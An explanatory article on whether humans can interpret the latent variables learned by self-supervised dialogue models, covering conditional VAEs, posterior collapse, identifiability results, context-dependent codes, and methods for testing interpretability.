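# Can people interpret what self-supervised latent-variable dialogue models learn, and do added annotations help?

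## What is a latent-variable dialogue model, and what would make its features interpretable?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person, either to get something done, such as finding a restaurant, or just to chat. A latent-variable dialogue model is a dialogue system that first draws a value for a hidden quantity, the latent variable, and then writes a reply that depends on that value. The variable is called "latent" because it doesn't appear in the training data, which are transcripts of conversations with no labels for what each reply was meant to do. Training is self-supervised, which means that its targets come from the transcripts themselves (usually the next utterance) and not from human labels.

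Researchers hope that such a variable will come to represent what a reply does, with one value for asking a question, another for giving an address, and another for saying goodbye. They call a latent variable meant to work this way a latent action. If this worked, a person could look at the value to know what the system was about to do, and could change it to get a different kind of reply. Most dialogue studies of whether people can recognise what these variables encode, and whether labels would help, date from 2017 to 2023, when an explicit latent variable was a practical option for chatbots. Most large conversational models in 2026 lack one, but researchers now ask the same questions about their internal states.

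### Hand-written actions, and why researchers gave them up

In older dialogue systems, the actions were not hidden, because engineers wrote the list of them. These actions were called dialogue acts. A dialogue act is the function of an utterance, not its wording or subject. For example, "Could you give me the phone number?" and "What's their number?" are both requests. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Stolcke et al., 2000) used acts such as statement, question, agreement, apology and backchannel (a listener's "uh-huh"). People applied these categories to telephone conversations with 84% accuracy, compared with 71% for a statistical tagger working from transcripts and 35% for a chance baseline.

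The classical system was built around these acts. *Latent-IM* (Avsian, Dokme and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which a dialogue manager kept an estimate of the state of the conversation (the user wants Indian food, price unknown), a policy chose the next action from the list (request the price range), and a generator put the action into words. The log of such a system is very easy to interpret because people invented its symbols, such as "request", and know what they mean.

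Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018), in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, point out that designing a scheme by hand to cover all of a system's fine-grained actions soon becomes intractable as the domain grows. Wen, Miao and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Intention Dialogue Models*, similarly argue that the dialogue acts passed between modules in task-oriented systems amount to a fixed set of handcrafted intentions, which does not extend to more complex tasks. The problem is worse in open conversation, where a chatbot may talk about anything and so faces a vast number of possible decisions.

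So researchers turned to end-to-end models, in which one network, the encoder, reads the conversation so far and another, the decoder, writes the next utterance word by word. Training makes the replies in the corpus as probable as possible. Designers no longer have to list the dialogue acts, but the model no longer chooses an explicit act that people can inspect. These models also tended to give dull, generic replies like "I don't know", a problem that Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) describe in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*.

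Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2017), attribute dull replies to the point at which randomness enters the model. A plain encoder-decoder makes random choices only when it picks the next word. The topic of a reply therefore isn't settled until the first topical word happens to come up mid-sentence, and every later word can change it. With a latent variable, the model chooses the topic before it generates the first word.

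Most early latent-variable models aimed to fix the dull replies rather than the missing action, although a latent variable seemed able to fix both. Zhao and colleagues (2018) remark that earlier work on dialogue generation had mostly ignored what the latent variables meant. A model built to vary its replies can succeed at that even if people can't interpret its latent variable.

### One reply, step by step

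Suppose a user writes to a restaurant-finding service, "I'd like somewhere cheap that does Indian food." That message, with anything before it, is the context, c. The reply that a person actually gave, recorded in the corpus, is x. Here it is "Which part of town would you like?" The person could also reasonably have recommended a restaurant or said how many there were. The latent variable z is meant to account for this range of possible replies to the same context.

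Let z take just three values, 1, 2 and 3. The model then needs three parts.

The prior network gives p(z|c), the probability of each value given the context alone. Say it gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The decoder gives p(x|z,c), the probability of a particular reply x given the context c and a value of z. Suppose it gives the sentence about the part of town a probability of 0.02 when z = 1, but 0.0001 when z = 2 or z = 3, because with those values it mostly produces recommendations or apologies.

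The recognition network gives q(z|x,c), an estimate of which value of z best accounts for the reply, based on both the reply and the context. Here that value should be 1. The system uses this network only during training. When it talks to a real user, there is no reply yet, so z has to come from the prior network.

The reader of this example supplies the label "ask" for the value 1. The training data contain no such label, and a second training run might give the same replies the value 3 or split them between two values.

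These three parts come from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE encodes each piece of data x into a latent variable z and learns to reconstruct the data from it. The original version has no context, so its prior is a fixed distribution p(z) and its recognition network takes only x as input. The conditional VAE adds the context c to every part, and Zhao and colleagues (2017) adapted it to dialogue. Their context consisted of the nine preceding utterances, a marker for who was speaking, and the topic of the call. Their z was a list of 200 numbers.

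### The training objective

Ideally one would train the model to maximise log p(x|c), the log-probability of the real reply given the context. That requires adding up over all the values z could take, weighting each by its prior probability. With three values the sum is easy. With a list of 200 continuous numbers it is intractable. The conditional VAE therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x|c), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

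log p(x|c) ≥ E[ log p(x|z,c) ] − KL( q(z|x,c) ‖ p(z|c) )

The first term on the right is reconstruction. It measures how probable the decoder makes the real reply when given a z drawn from the recognition network, and E stands for the average over such draws. The term is high when z carries information that helps the decoder reproduce the reply.

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the guess made using the reply with the guess made without it. One can think of it as a penalty on every bit of information about the reply that z carries and the context did not already supply. The penalty is needed because z comes from the prior during a conversation, so the decoder must be trained on values that the prior would plausibly give.

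In the restaurant example, if the recognition network puts all its weight on z = 1, the reconstruction term is ln 0.02, or about −3.912, and the penalty is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.511. The ELBO is therefore about −4.423. Summing over all three values of z gives the exact log-likelihood, ln 0.01204, or about −4.420, so the bound is nearly tight. The small gap is the divergence between the recognition network's distribution over z and the one that exact inference would give.

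A decoder could instead give the sentence the same probability, 0.01204, whatever z is. The reconstruction term is then −4.420, and the recognition network can copy the prior, which makes the KL penalty zero. The total is slightly better than before, even though the model makes no use of z. Posterior collapse, the training failure in which z carries almost no information about the data, starts from near-ties like this one.

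### Continuous and categorical variables

The latent variable z can be continuous or categorical. A continuous z is usually a vector drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the network computes. Training such a model is fairly easy because each sample can be written as the mean plus the spread times random noise. A small change in the network's parameters then produces a small change in the sample, so gradients (which give the direction to adjust each parameter) can be computed through the sampling step.

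VHRED is an early dialogue model with a continuous latent variable, a vector z attached to each utterance. An encoder turns each utterance into a vector, and a second network summarises the utterances so far. The model samples z from a prior that depends on this summary, and the decoder writes the reply from the summary and z. Serban and colleagues trained VHRED on about 750,000 Twitter conversations. They say z corresponds to high-level decisions about the topic, the speaker's goals or the sentiment of the utterance.

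Their evidence for that reading is thin. Their analysis of the learned representations is one sentence, which reports that the model separated "how are you" replies from "thank you" replies, and also separated replies in Spanish or Dutch. The first distinction is something like a dialogue act, while the second is the language people were tweeting in. Training rewards only predicting the words of a reply, and both distinctions help with that.

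A categorical z picks one item from a finite set, as in the restaurant example. This makes it attractive to a human reader, who can collect every reply that received the value 7 and see what they share. There is no equally obvious way to read a point in a 200-dimensional space. When interpreting their model, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used three variables with five possible values each, which allows at most 125 codes. Each utterance gets one code, so "How are you?" might become 1-4-2.

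Gradients cannot pass through a hard choice, because a tiny change in the probabilities either leaves the chosen item the same or switches it to another. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduces a method that adds random noise to the log-probabilities and replaces the hard choice with weights that vary smoothly, so gradients can pass. A temperature setting controls how close the weights come to a single choice. Low temperatures make the gradients noisy, so training usually starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

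PLATO is a pre-trained dialogue model with a categorical latent variable, z, that has twenty possible values. Bao, He and colleagues (2019; published at ACL 2020) initialized a 12-layer transformer with the weights of the language model BERT and trained it further on 8.3 million samples from Twitter and Reddit. The researchers call each value of z a "latent speech act" and stress that the model learns it without human annotation.

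Like a conditional VAE, PLATO has a recognition step that estimates z from the context and the real reply, but it has no prior network and no KL penalty. To answer a user, it writes one candidate reply for each of the twenty values of z, then keeps the one with the highest score on a separate measure of coherence with the context. A classical policy selects an action before finding words for it, whereas PLATO writes the replies first, and the selected "act" is the value of z that produced the best-scoring reply.

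In one of their examples, a person plans to walk into the Appalachian Mountains and never come back. Different values of z produce different replies: a remark that the mountains are beautiful, a reassurance that the person will return, and an endorsement of the plan. The experiments measure the quality of the replies, but they don't test whether value 12, which produces the reassurance here, also does so in other conversations, and they don't label any of the twenty values.

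The 11-billion-parameter successor, *PLATO-XL* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2021), dropped the latent variable and was trained only to predict the next reply. More recently, *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) tries to add a latent variable, meant to represent the strategy behind a solution, to a language model that has already been trained.

### Two conditions for a readable latent action

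Zhao and colleagues (2018) set two conditions for the latent action z to be interpretable. It should capture salient sentence-level features of the reply, and its meaning should not depend on the context.

The first condition, which they call self-evident, requires choosing what the features should be salient for. They trained two versions of their model, one to reconstruct an utterance and one to predict the utterances before and after it. The second version would group "Can I get a restaurant" with "I am looking for a restaurant" because similar utterances come before and after them. The first may keep them apart because their words differ. Both versions capture real properties of the sentences, but only the second version's grouping looks like a dialogue act.

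The second condition matters because if value 7 means "ask" in one conversation and "apologise" in another, a person who gathers all the replies with value 7 will find a mix that no single name fits.

Wen and colleagues trained a restaurant dialogue system with up to 100 latent intentions and initialized it by automatically clustering part of the training replies. The cluster for intention 0 held 138 replies built around "thank" and "goodbye", so a reader might have labelled it "closing". But in one sample conversation, intention 0 produced an apology that there were no Indonesian restaurants, then a count of restaurants in the east of town, then a recommendation, and only then a goodbye. The label would have been wrong for the first three replies. Wen and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to noise in the inference procedure.

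Zhao and colleagues (2018) would point to a further cause, the design of the conditional VAE. Its decoder receives both z and the context, so z only has to supply what the context doesn't determine, and that differs from one conversation to the next. In their own model, the recognition network therefore receives only the reply, which makes it q(z|x) instead of q(z|x,c). Afterwards, they train a policy network to predict z from the context and a decoder to generate replies from z and the context.

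With this remedy, the recognition network never sees the context, so it cannot tell whether "yes" answers a question, accepts an offer or merely shows that the speaker is listening. But the condition requires only that a symbol mean the same thing everywhere, so the network could still use the context. "Accept" can have a constant meaning even if recognizing an acceptance requires looking at the previous turn.

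Altabaa and Lafferty's work partly supports this. Their recognition network reads both the problem and the solution. To test whether values of z have stable meanings, they take a value drawn for one problem, reuse it on a related problem, and check whether the two solutions follow the same strategy. With a modified training objective, the strategies matched well on synthetic tasks such as sorting and path-finding. But when one model had to cover several kinds of task, the same region of the latent space corresponded to different strategies for different kinds of task. Dialogue doesn't divide neatly into kinds of task, so stable meanings should be harder to achieve there.

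### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Researchers use the word "interpretable" for at least three properties, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A feature is nameable if a person can look at examples of it and say what they have in common, and if other people, given that name, agree on which new examples belong. A feature predicts human labels if knowing its value helps to guess an utterance's annotation, which is the label given by a person or by a classifier trained on people's labels. The usual measures are homogeneity, a score for how close each cluster is to containing only one labelled class, and probes, small classifiers trained to predict the label from a model's internal state. A feature controls the reply if changing its value changes what the system says in the expected way.

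A latent value can be easy to name, match an annotated label, or control the reply without doing all three. For example, one value might cover all the replies that give a street address, which anyone could name. If the annotation scheme groups these replies with opening hours and phone numbers under a broad "inform" label, the value predicts the label well, but the label doesn't show that the replies give addresses. Another value might reliably make replies shorter, more formal and more likely to mention a price, but match no dialogue act and have no short name.

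The gap between predicting labels and controlling replies also occurs in practice. Before adding a latent variable, Altabaa and Lafferty trained probes on their language model's internal states and could identify which strategy a solution was following. They then added a latent variable, z, and trained it with the standard ELBO, but changing z did not change the strategy.

Avsian and colleagues build the same separation into a dialogue system. They work with large speech models and five conversational moves, such as acknowledging, checking and querying. Predicting which move a person would make next is one task, which they call selection, and getting the model to produce a given move is another, which they call realization. A trained controller reads the model's internal state to do the first. For the second they add a vector to that internal state while the model is writing. For one move,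 the reply to a question, they switch the added vector off, because the untouched model produces that move more reliably by itself. (Both parts use human labels, so this is not a case of self-supervised features.)

### The corpora

Studies of these models often use the same five collections of conversations. A collection's labels strongly affect what researchers can test with it.

- Switchboard holds 2,400 two-person telephone conversations on set topics; people labelled 1,155 of them with dialogue acts, and Zhao and colleagues (2017) filled in the rest with a classifier that was right 77.3% of the time and distinguished 42 acts.
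- DailyDialog holds 13,118 conversations about everyday life, with human labels for dialogue act and emotion.
- Stanford Multi-Domain holds 3,031 task-oriented dialogues about navigation, weather and scheduling, in which a person plays the part of the machine; Zhao and colleagues (2018) used it without any manual annotation and had to ask people what the latent actions meant.
- CamRest676 holds 676 typed dialogues about finding a restaurant in Cambridge, England, backed by a database of 99 restaurants.
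- MultiWOZ, from 2018, holds roughly ten thousand typed dialogues that range over hotels, trains, restaurants and other tourist services, with labels for what the user wants and, in later versions, for the dialogue acts of both sides.

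## Why can training without labels produce features people do not recognise?

People may be unable to interpret a latent variable for two reasons. The variable may be empty, so that its value has nothing to do with the reply, or it may carry plenty of information in a form that matches no description a person would give. Posterior collapse makes variables empty. Unreadable variables have other causes: many different codes fit the training data equally well, a code can change its meaning with the context, and some patterns that predict words correspond to no human category. Preventing collapse therefore doesn't make a variable readable, because adding information to a code doesn't make the code easier to interpret.

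### Many codes fit the data equally well

Suppose a travel-booking system has a latent variable made of two numbers. The first, z1, is negative when the reply requests something and positive when it gives information. The second, z2, is negative for restaurants and positive for hotels. The two numbers have independent standard normal priors, as is usual in a VAE. A person could probably work out what each number represents after reading a few dozen replies.

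Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2, u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2

The probability density of two independent standard normals depends only on z1² + z2², the squared distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change distances. So u1 and u2 are independent standard normals too. A second decoder can rotate them back and then do whatever the first decoder did, so every reply in the corpus has the same probability as before.

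But neither coordinate now separates restaurants from hotels, or requests from information, on its own. A restaurant request at (−1, −1) moves to (0, −1.41), and hotel information at (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.41), so both now have u1 = 0. Someone who sorts the replies by u1 finds hotel requests at one end, restaurant information at the other, and a mix of restaurant requests and hotel information in between.

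Categorical variables have the same problem. Let b1 be 0 for a request and 1 for information, and let b2 be 0 for a restaurant and 1 for a hotel. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. We can replace b1 with a1 = b1 XOR b2, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match, and keep a2 = b2.

| Reply | b1 | b2 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
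| Restaurant information | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hotel request | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hotel information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new code keeps all the information, since b1 can be recovered as a1 XOR a2. But a reader cannot learn a reply's purpose or topic from a1 alone. Among replies with a1 = 0, half are requests and half give information, and half concern restaurants and half hotels. Someone who reads both bits together can still name all four combinations, but naming combinations takes many more names in larger codes. With three variables of five values each, as in the model that Zhao and colleagues (2018) interpreted, 15 names are enough if each variable has its own meaning, but there may be 125 to learn if only complete codes have meanings.

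Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is a general problem. A representation is disentangled if each latent variable corresponds to one underlying factor of the data. For any latent vector z with two or more independent continuous components, there are infinitely many invertible functions f that make every component of f(z) depend on every component of z but leave the distribution of the vector unchanged. A model that generates the data from f(z) therefore fits exactly as well as one that generates it from z, and a representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the other. The result also holds for uniform variables, so it doesn't depend on the rotational symmetry of the normal distribution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*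 (2020) points out that more data would not help, because the two models would fit even infinitely many observations equally well.

The theorem concerns methods that use only the data, and it allows that real models and data sets may have structure that happens to favour the right answer. To see how much that structure helps in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six VAE variants, each with an extra incentive to disentangle, with six strengths of that incentive, seven image data sets and fifty random seeds. They knew the factors behind each image, such as an object's shape or position, so they could score how well the latent variables matched those factors.

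The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

Without labels, there is no obvious way to identify the runs that happened to score well. Quantities computed from unlabelled data, such as the ELBO or the reconstruction error, did not reliably track the scores. Settings that had done best on one data set did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials on another data set, and in 54.9% when the scoring method also changed.

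These were mostly pictures of simple or toy-like objects, and the scores measure agreement with known factors, not whether people could name what a variable encodes. Still, I see little reason to expect dialogue to be easier. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind a reply, and two runs of the same dialogue model could differ in the meaning of their variables as well as the numbering.

### Biases that favour some codes over others

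Real VAEs do better than the theorem might suggest, and *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) explains why. The paper confirms that, with the usual prior, rotating the encoder and decoder together changes neither the likelihood nor the ELBO. But the encoder in an ordinary VAE adds independent noise to each latent coordinate, mainly because this is convenient to compute. A rotated code would generally need correlated noise, which such an encoder cannot produce, so the original and rotated codes no longer have the same ELBO.

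Noise in the latent variable damages the reconstruction, but reducing the noise increases the KL penalty. The model does best when it can encode a few important coordinates precisely and leave the others noisy. Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with two latent coordinates, where noise in the first does 50 units of damage and noise in the second does 3. With the best split of a fixed total precision, the expected error is about 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the damage to 30.5 and 22.5. Neither coordinate can then safely be noisy, and the lowest achievable error rises to about 52.4, so training favours the unrotated code.

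This pressure generally favours coordinates that change the output in perpendicular directions, much like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, a VAE with a reweighted KL penalty scored 0.33 out of 1 for disentanglement, but only 0.12 when its encoder could produce correlated noise. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports a similar contrast on the same images. So the bias is real, but even the higher score is far from full disentanglement.

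Whether a model learns recognisable features also depends on how the data happens to vary. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) made small changes to standard image sets that preserved all the underlying factors but altered the amount of variation in each direction. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors. In dialogue, the largest variation in wording may well come from the topic, since replies about hotels and restaurants use different nouns, while a request and a statement about the same hotel share many words. A model that favours the largest variation could therefore learn a topic variable that people can easily name, but no variable for the action, such as requesting or stating.

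In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) turn the bias into an assumption by defining concepts as factors that change the data in perpendicular directions. They prove that such factors are identifiable, meaning that the data and the model's assumptions determine them, except for harmless changes such as renaming. The proof requires that at most one factor be normally distributed if the factors are independent, or that every combination of their values be possible if they are dependent.

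This result is better read as an example of the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Dialogue fits the assumption poorly because words don't provide the smooth map from factors to data that the proof needs, and many combinations of factors never occur (a goodbye, for example, has no price range).

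### What side information can restore

Another solution, described in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019), is to observe an extra variable, u, alongside each piece of data. This could be a class label, but it could also be a time index or the preceding data, which require no annotation.

The 45-degree example shows why u helps. Suppose that early in a conversation, replies vary a lot between requests and information but hardly at all between restaurants and hotels, and that later the reverse is true. The early replies then form an ellipse stretched along the z1 axis instead of a round cloud, and the later ones form an ellipse stretched along z2. The rotation tilts both ellipses, which makes u1 and u2 correlated at each stage. A model that requires its latent variables to be independent at each stage can no longer use the rotated code.

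Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, with an additional observed variable u, latent variables are identifiable up to a linear mixture under several conditions. Given u, the latent variables must be independent and come from a broad family of distributions that includes the normal. The data must be a fixed one-to-one function of these variables, plus noise. With n latent variables that have k parameters each, u must also take at least nk + 1 values with sufficiently different effects. The latent variables are then usually identifiable up to reordering and separate rescaling. One exception is when they are normally distributed and u shifts only their means, because rotations then can't be detected. In a simulation with five latent variables and forty time segments, the method recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones exceeded 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants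 failed.

The theorem does not directly cover dialogue models, although it seems relevant because the conditional VAE already has a prior p(z|c) that depends on the context. In the theorem, u affects only the latent variables, whereas a dialogue decoder also receives the context directly, so the same latent value can mean different things in different contexts. Text is also discrete, and Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in their proof for discrete data and withdrew that part of the claim. Their simulations still suggest that identification is possible with discrete data.

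More recent theory deals with text directly. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden discrete concepts generate both a passage and its next token (a word or piece of a word). If the tokens are varied enough and the text nearly determines the concepts, along with some regularity conditions, a model trained to predict the next token ends up with an internal representation f(x) of roughly this form:

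f(x) ≈ A · [log p(concepts | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts, b is a constant, and A is an unknown matrix that mixes the entries of the list. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) also derives a linear mixture plus a shift for another family of predictive models. A probe trained on labels may be able to undo such a mixture, but a person looking at one coordinate at a time sees only the mixed values. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people can interpret individual coordinates.

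Avoiding this mixing takes stronger assumptions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that the discrete concepts behind a text can be identified, up to relabelling their values, provided that a particular hierarchy of choices produced the text. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) requires each latent variable to affect a different set of observed variables, and looks for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latent and observed variables. Its example is a robot that must slide a cup without moving a knife. If one latent variable mixes the two objects' positions, changing it moves both. Mixed variables would make dialogue hard to control in the same way, since changing one could turn a request into a statement of information and also turn a restaurant into a hotel. But sentences have no fixed positions where the act and the topic appear separately,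 so it's unclear how well the assumption applies to dialogue.

Exact identifiability may be too strict a standard. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) show that it fails almost everywhere when a model must also learn the distribution of its latent variables. They also show that the resulting ambiguity is small when there are many observed variables. This second result is reassuring only for models whose structure already rules out large ambiguities, such as a 45-degree rotation.

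### A code can change meaning with the context

In the XOR example, suppose the user's last message already shows whether the conversation is about restaurants or hotels. The decoder can get the topic, b2, from the context, so z only has to supply the act, b1. Setting z = b1 would do this, but z = b1 XOR b2 works just as well. The value 0 then means "request" in restaurant conversations and "information" in hotel conversations. The decoder can use the topic to recover the act from z, so it reconstructs the reply equally well. The prior network also receives the context and can swap its probabilities to match, so the KL penalty stays the same.

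A variable with three values allows six assignments of meanings to values, and a sufficiently flexible model can use any of the six in each context. Ten contexts therefore allow 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, codes with the same ELBO. Real networks share parameters across contexts, so each value is likely to keep its meaning across similar contexts, but the objective does not favour keeping meanings constant across dissimilar ones.

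Zhao and colleagues make this point using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The conditional VAE encourages z to be informative about the reply given the context. In the example above, z fully determines the act once the topic is known, but provides no information about the act on its own.

Their remedy, learning the code z without the context, discourages such switching. But if z has several components, the meaning of one can still depend on the value of another, because the network that reconstructs the reply receives them all.

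### A variable can carry no information at all

Rotated and context-dependent codes are full of information, whereas a collapsed variable has none. The near-tie behind posterior collapse appeared earlier for a single reply. Averaging the KL penalty over a whole data set shows what the objective is penalising. For a model without context, the average penalty is

E[ log q(z|x) − log p(z) ]

Let q(z) be the average of q(z|x) over the data, which gives how often the recognition network uses each value overall. Adding and subtracting log q(z) splits the penalty in two:

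E[ log q(z|x) − log q(z) ] + E[ log q(z) − log p(z) ] = I(Z,X) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The first part, I(Z,X), is the mutual information between the latent variable and the data. The second part measures how far the latent variable's overall distribution is from the prior.

For example, suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of requests and statements, and z has two values with equal prior probability. If a recognition network assigns 1 to every request and 2 to every statement, the average penalty is ln 2, all of it due to the information z carries about the input. If the network assigns 1 to everything, the average penalty is still ln 2, but all of it is due to the overall distribution of z differing from the prior. The ordinary penalty is therefore the same for a perfectly informative variable and a useless one.

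Storing more information in z does not by itself raise the ELBO. Let H(X) be the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the sentences are, and let I(Z,X) be the information z carries about them. The reconstruction term can be at most −H(X) + I(Z,X), because z can improve reconstruction by no more than I(Z,X). Subtracting the penalty cancels this gain, so the ELBO can never exceed −H(X). A decoder powerful enough to model the sentences alone reaches that limit while ignoring z. Using z therefore helps only where the decoder models the sentences poorly without it, and z is even less useful when the decoder has other sources of information, such as attention to the context.

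Zhao and colleagues remove the charge for information by adding I(Z,X) back to the objective. Their model, DI-VAE, maximises

E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The remaining penalty only encourages the model to use each value about as often as the prior specifies. Computing q(z) exactly would require a pass over the whole corpus, so the method averages the recognition network's output over each training batch. With a batch of one sentence, this would be the same as the ordinary penalty. Information rose as the batch size increased from 2 to 60, with little gain after 30.

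They compared several models on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, using twenty latent variables with ten values each. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word when it reconstructs a sentence, so lower is better.

| Model | Mutual information | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete VAE, standard training | 0 | not reported |
| Discrete VAE with training aids | 0.286 | 70.84 |
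| Discrete autoencoder, no KL penalty | 0.349 | 66.49 |
| DI-VAE | 1.18 | 52.53 |

The discrete VAE had two training aids, a KL penalty that starts small and grows, and an extra task of predicting which words a sentence contains, regardless of order. Even with both, it kept about a quarter as much information as DI-VAE. A version trained without the penalty also fell short of DI-VAE, because it overfitted its training sentences.

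On DailyDialog, where the models predicted the neighbouring utterances, the new objective raised the information from 0.081 to 1.028, but the version with no penalty reached 1.359. Its predictions were no better, so some of the extra information was of little use for the task.

Splitting the code into several small variables increased the information it carried, but also made XOR-style scrambling possible. With a budget of about 1,000 possible codes, mutual information was 0.335 for one variable with 1,000 values, 0.607 for three variables with ten values each, and 0.809 for five variables with four values each. A single categorical variable can only have its values renamed, but a reader would have to make sense of up to 1,000 names. Mutual information is exactly the same for the readable pair (b1, b2) and the scrambled pair (a1, a2), so it can't be used to tell which code is better for people.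 Finding out whether people could make sense of DI-VAE's codes took a separate test with human judges.

Collapse can also affect only part of a code. Rolínek and colleagues found that, early in training, VAEs settle into a state where some coordinates are precise and the decoder ignores the rest, which are almost pure noise. Someone who finds no pattern in a coordinate should therefore check whether the decoder ignores it before calling it hard to interpret.

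Posterior collapse has outlasted the dialogue models that made it prominent. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes how the informative solution abruptly disappears once a variance setting passes a critical value. *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes another remedy. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues, from linear models, that collapse reflects the data's failure to determine the latent factors uniquely. Collapse and rotation may therefore share a cause, but they need different remedies, since fixing the axes of a rotated code is a separate task from giving the model a reason to use a collapsed one.

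### Some predictive patterns have no human name

Even an informative variable with a stable meaning might track something that people have no concept for. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspected that the changes exploit real regularities in the data that people can't see.

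They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that class's label. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

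In a harsher version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label, so that everything visible in them suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the invisible patterns must predict the true classes in ordinary photographs. They conclude that models won't be both robust and interpretable unless people build human priors (assumptions about which features should count) into training.

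Researchers disagree about how far this applies to self-supervised models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images that contained only these imperceptible features and trained different kinds of model on them. On Tiny-ImageNet images, a model trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it had with natural images. A contrastive model, which learns without labels to give altered copies of an image similar representations, reached only 7.4%, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, reached 14.1%. When the images were built from features that people can see, the contrastive model reached 77.5% and the diffusion model 86.1%.

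Li and colleagues call the imperceptible features shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Their images came from classifiers trained with labels, so self-supervised models could still have unreadable shortcuts of their own. They also found that adversarial images made for one kind of training rarely fooled models trained another way, as one would expect if each kind of training produced its own shortcuts.

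Other work narrows the claim further. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network and involve no predictive feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the strange features are closely connected to visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they look.

This is only an analogy for dialogue, because a reader can see every word of a reply. An unfamiliar feature in dialogue would more likely be a combination of properties that occur together, such as being nine to twelve words long, opening with "okay" and containing a number. Knowing that a reply has these properties would help a decoder predict its words, which is all that reconstruction rewards. But the combination would not match any dialogue act or have a short name.

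If such shortcuts depend on the training task, changing the task can build in a human prior without labels. Zhao and colleagues did this by training a model to predict neighbouring utterances.

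## How can one test whether a feature is interpretable?

Training a model to predict neighbouring utterances may make its latent variable easier to interpret, but neither mutual information nor the ELBO measures interpretability. Researchers therefore need separate tests. Homogeneity scores and probes measure how well a feature predicts human labels, naming studies test whether people can say what the feature means, and interventions test whether it controls the reply.

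### Plots and selected examples

Many papers rely on plots, which are weaker evidence than any of these. Researchers can't directly plot a latent variable with 200 numbers, so they often use t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close. They colour each utterance's point by its dialogue act and look for clusters of one colour.

The islands may be real, but the method distorts their sizes and the distances between them, so these mean very little. Changing the main setting, roughly the number of neighbours each point should keep, can merge or split islands, and at some settings pure noise forms clumps. Even a real island may reflect something uninteresting. Backchannels such as "uh-huh" would stand apart from statements in any model that encodes utterance length. A classifier working in the original 200 dimensions would measure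 the separation without this distortion.

Selected examples don't show how many of a model's features are interpretable. Topic models learn groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) noted in *Reading Tea Leaves* that most papers on these models displayed some sample topics or just asserted that the topics were meaningful. With a dialogue model that has 125 codes, researchers could fill a table with five readable ones even if the other 120 were unreadable. Examples are evidence when researchers draw the codes and utterances at random and report the failures too.

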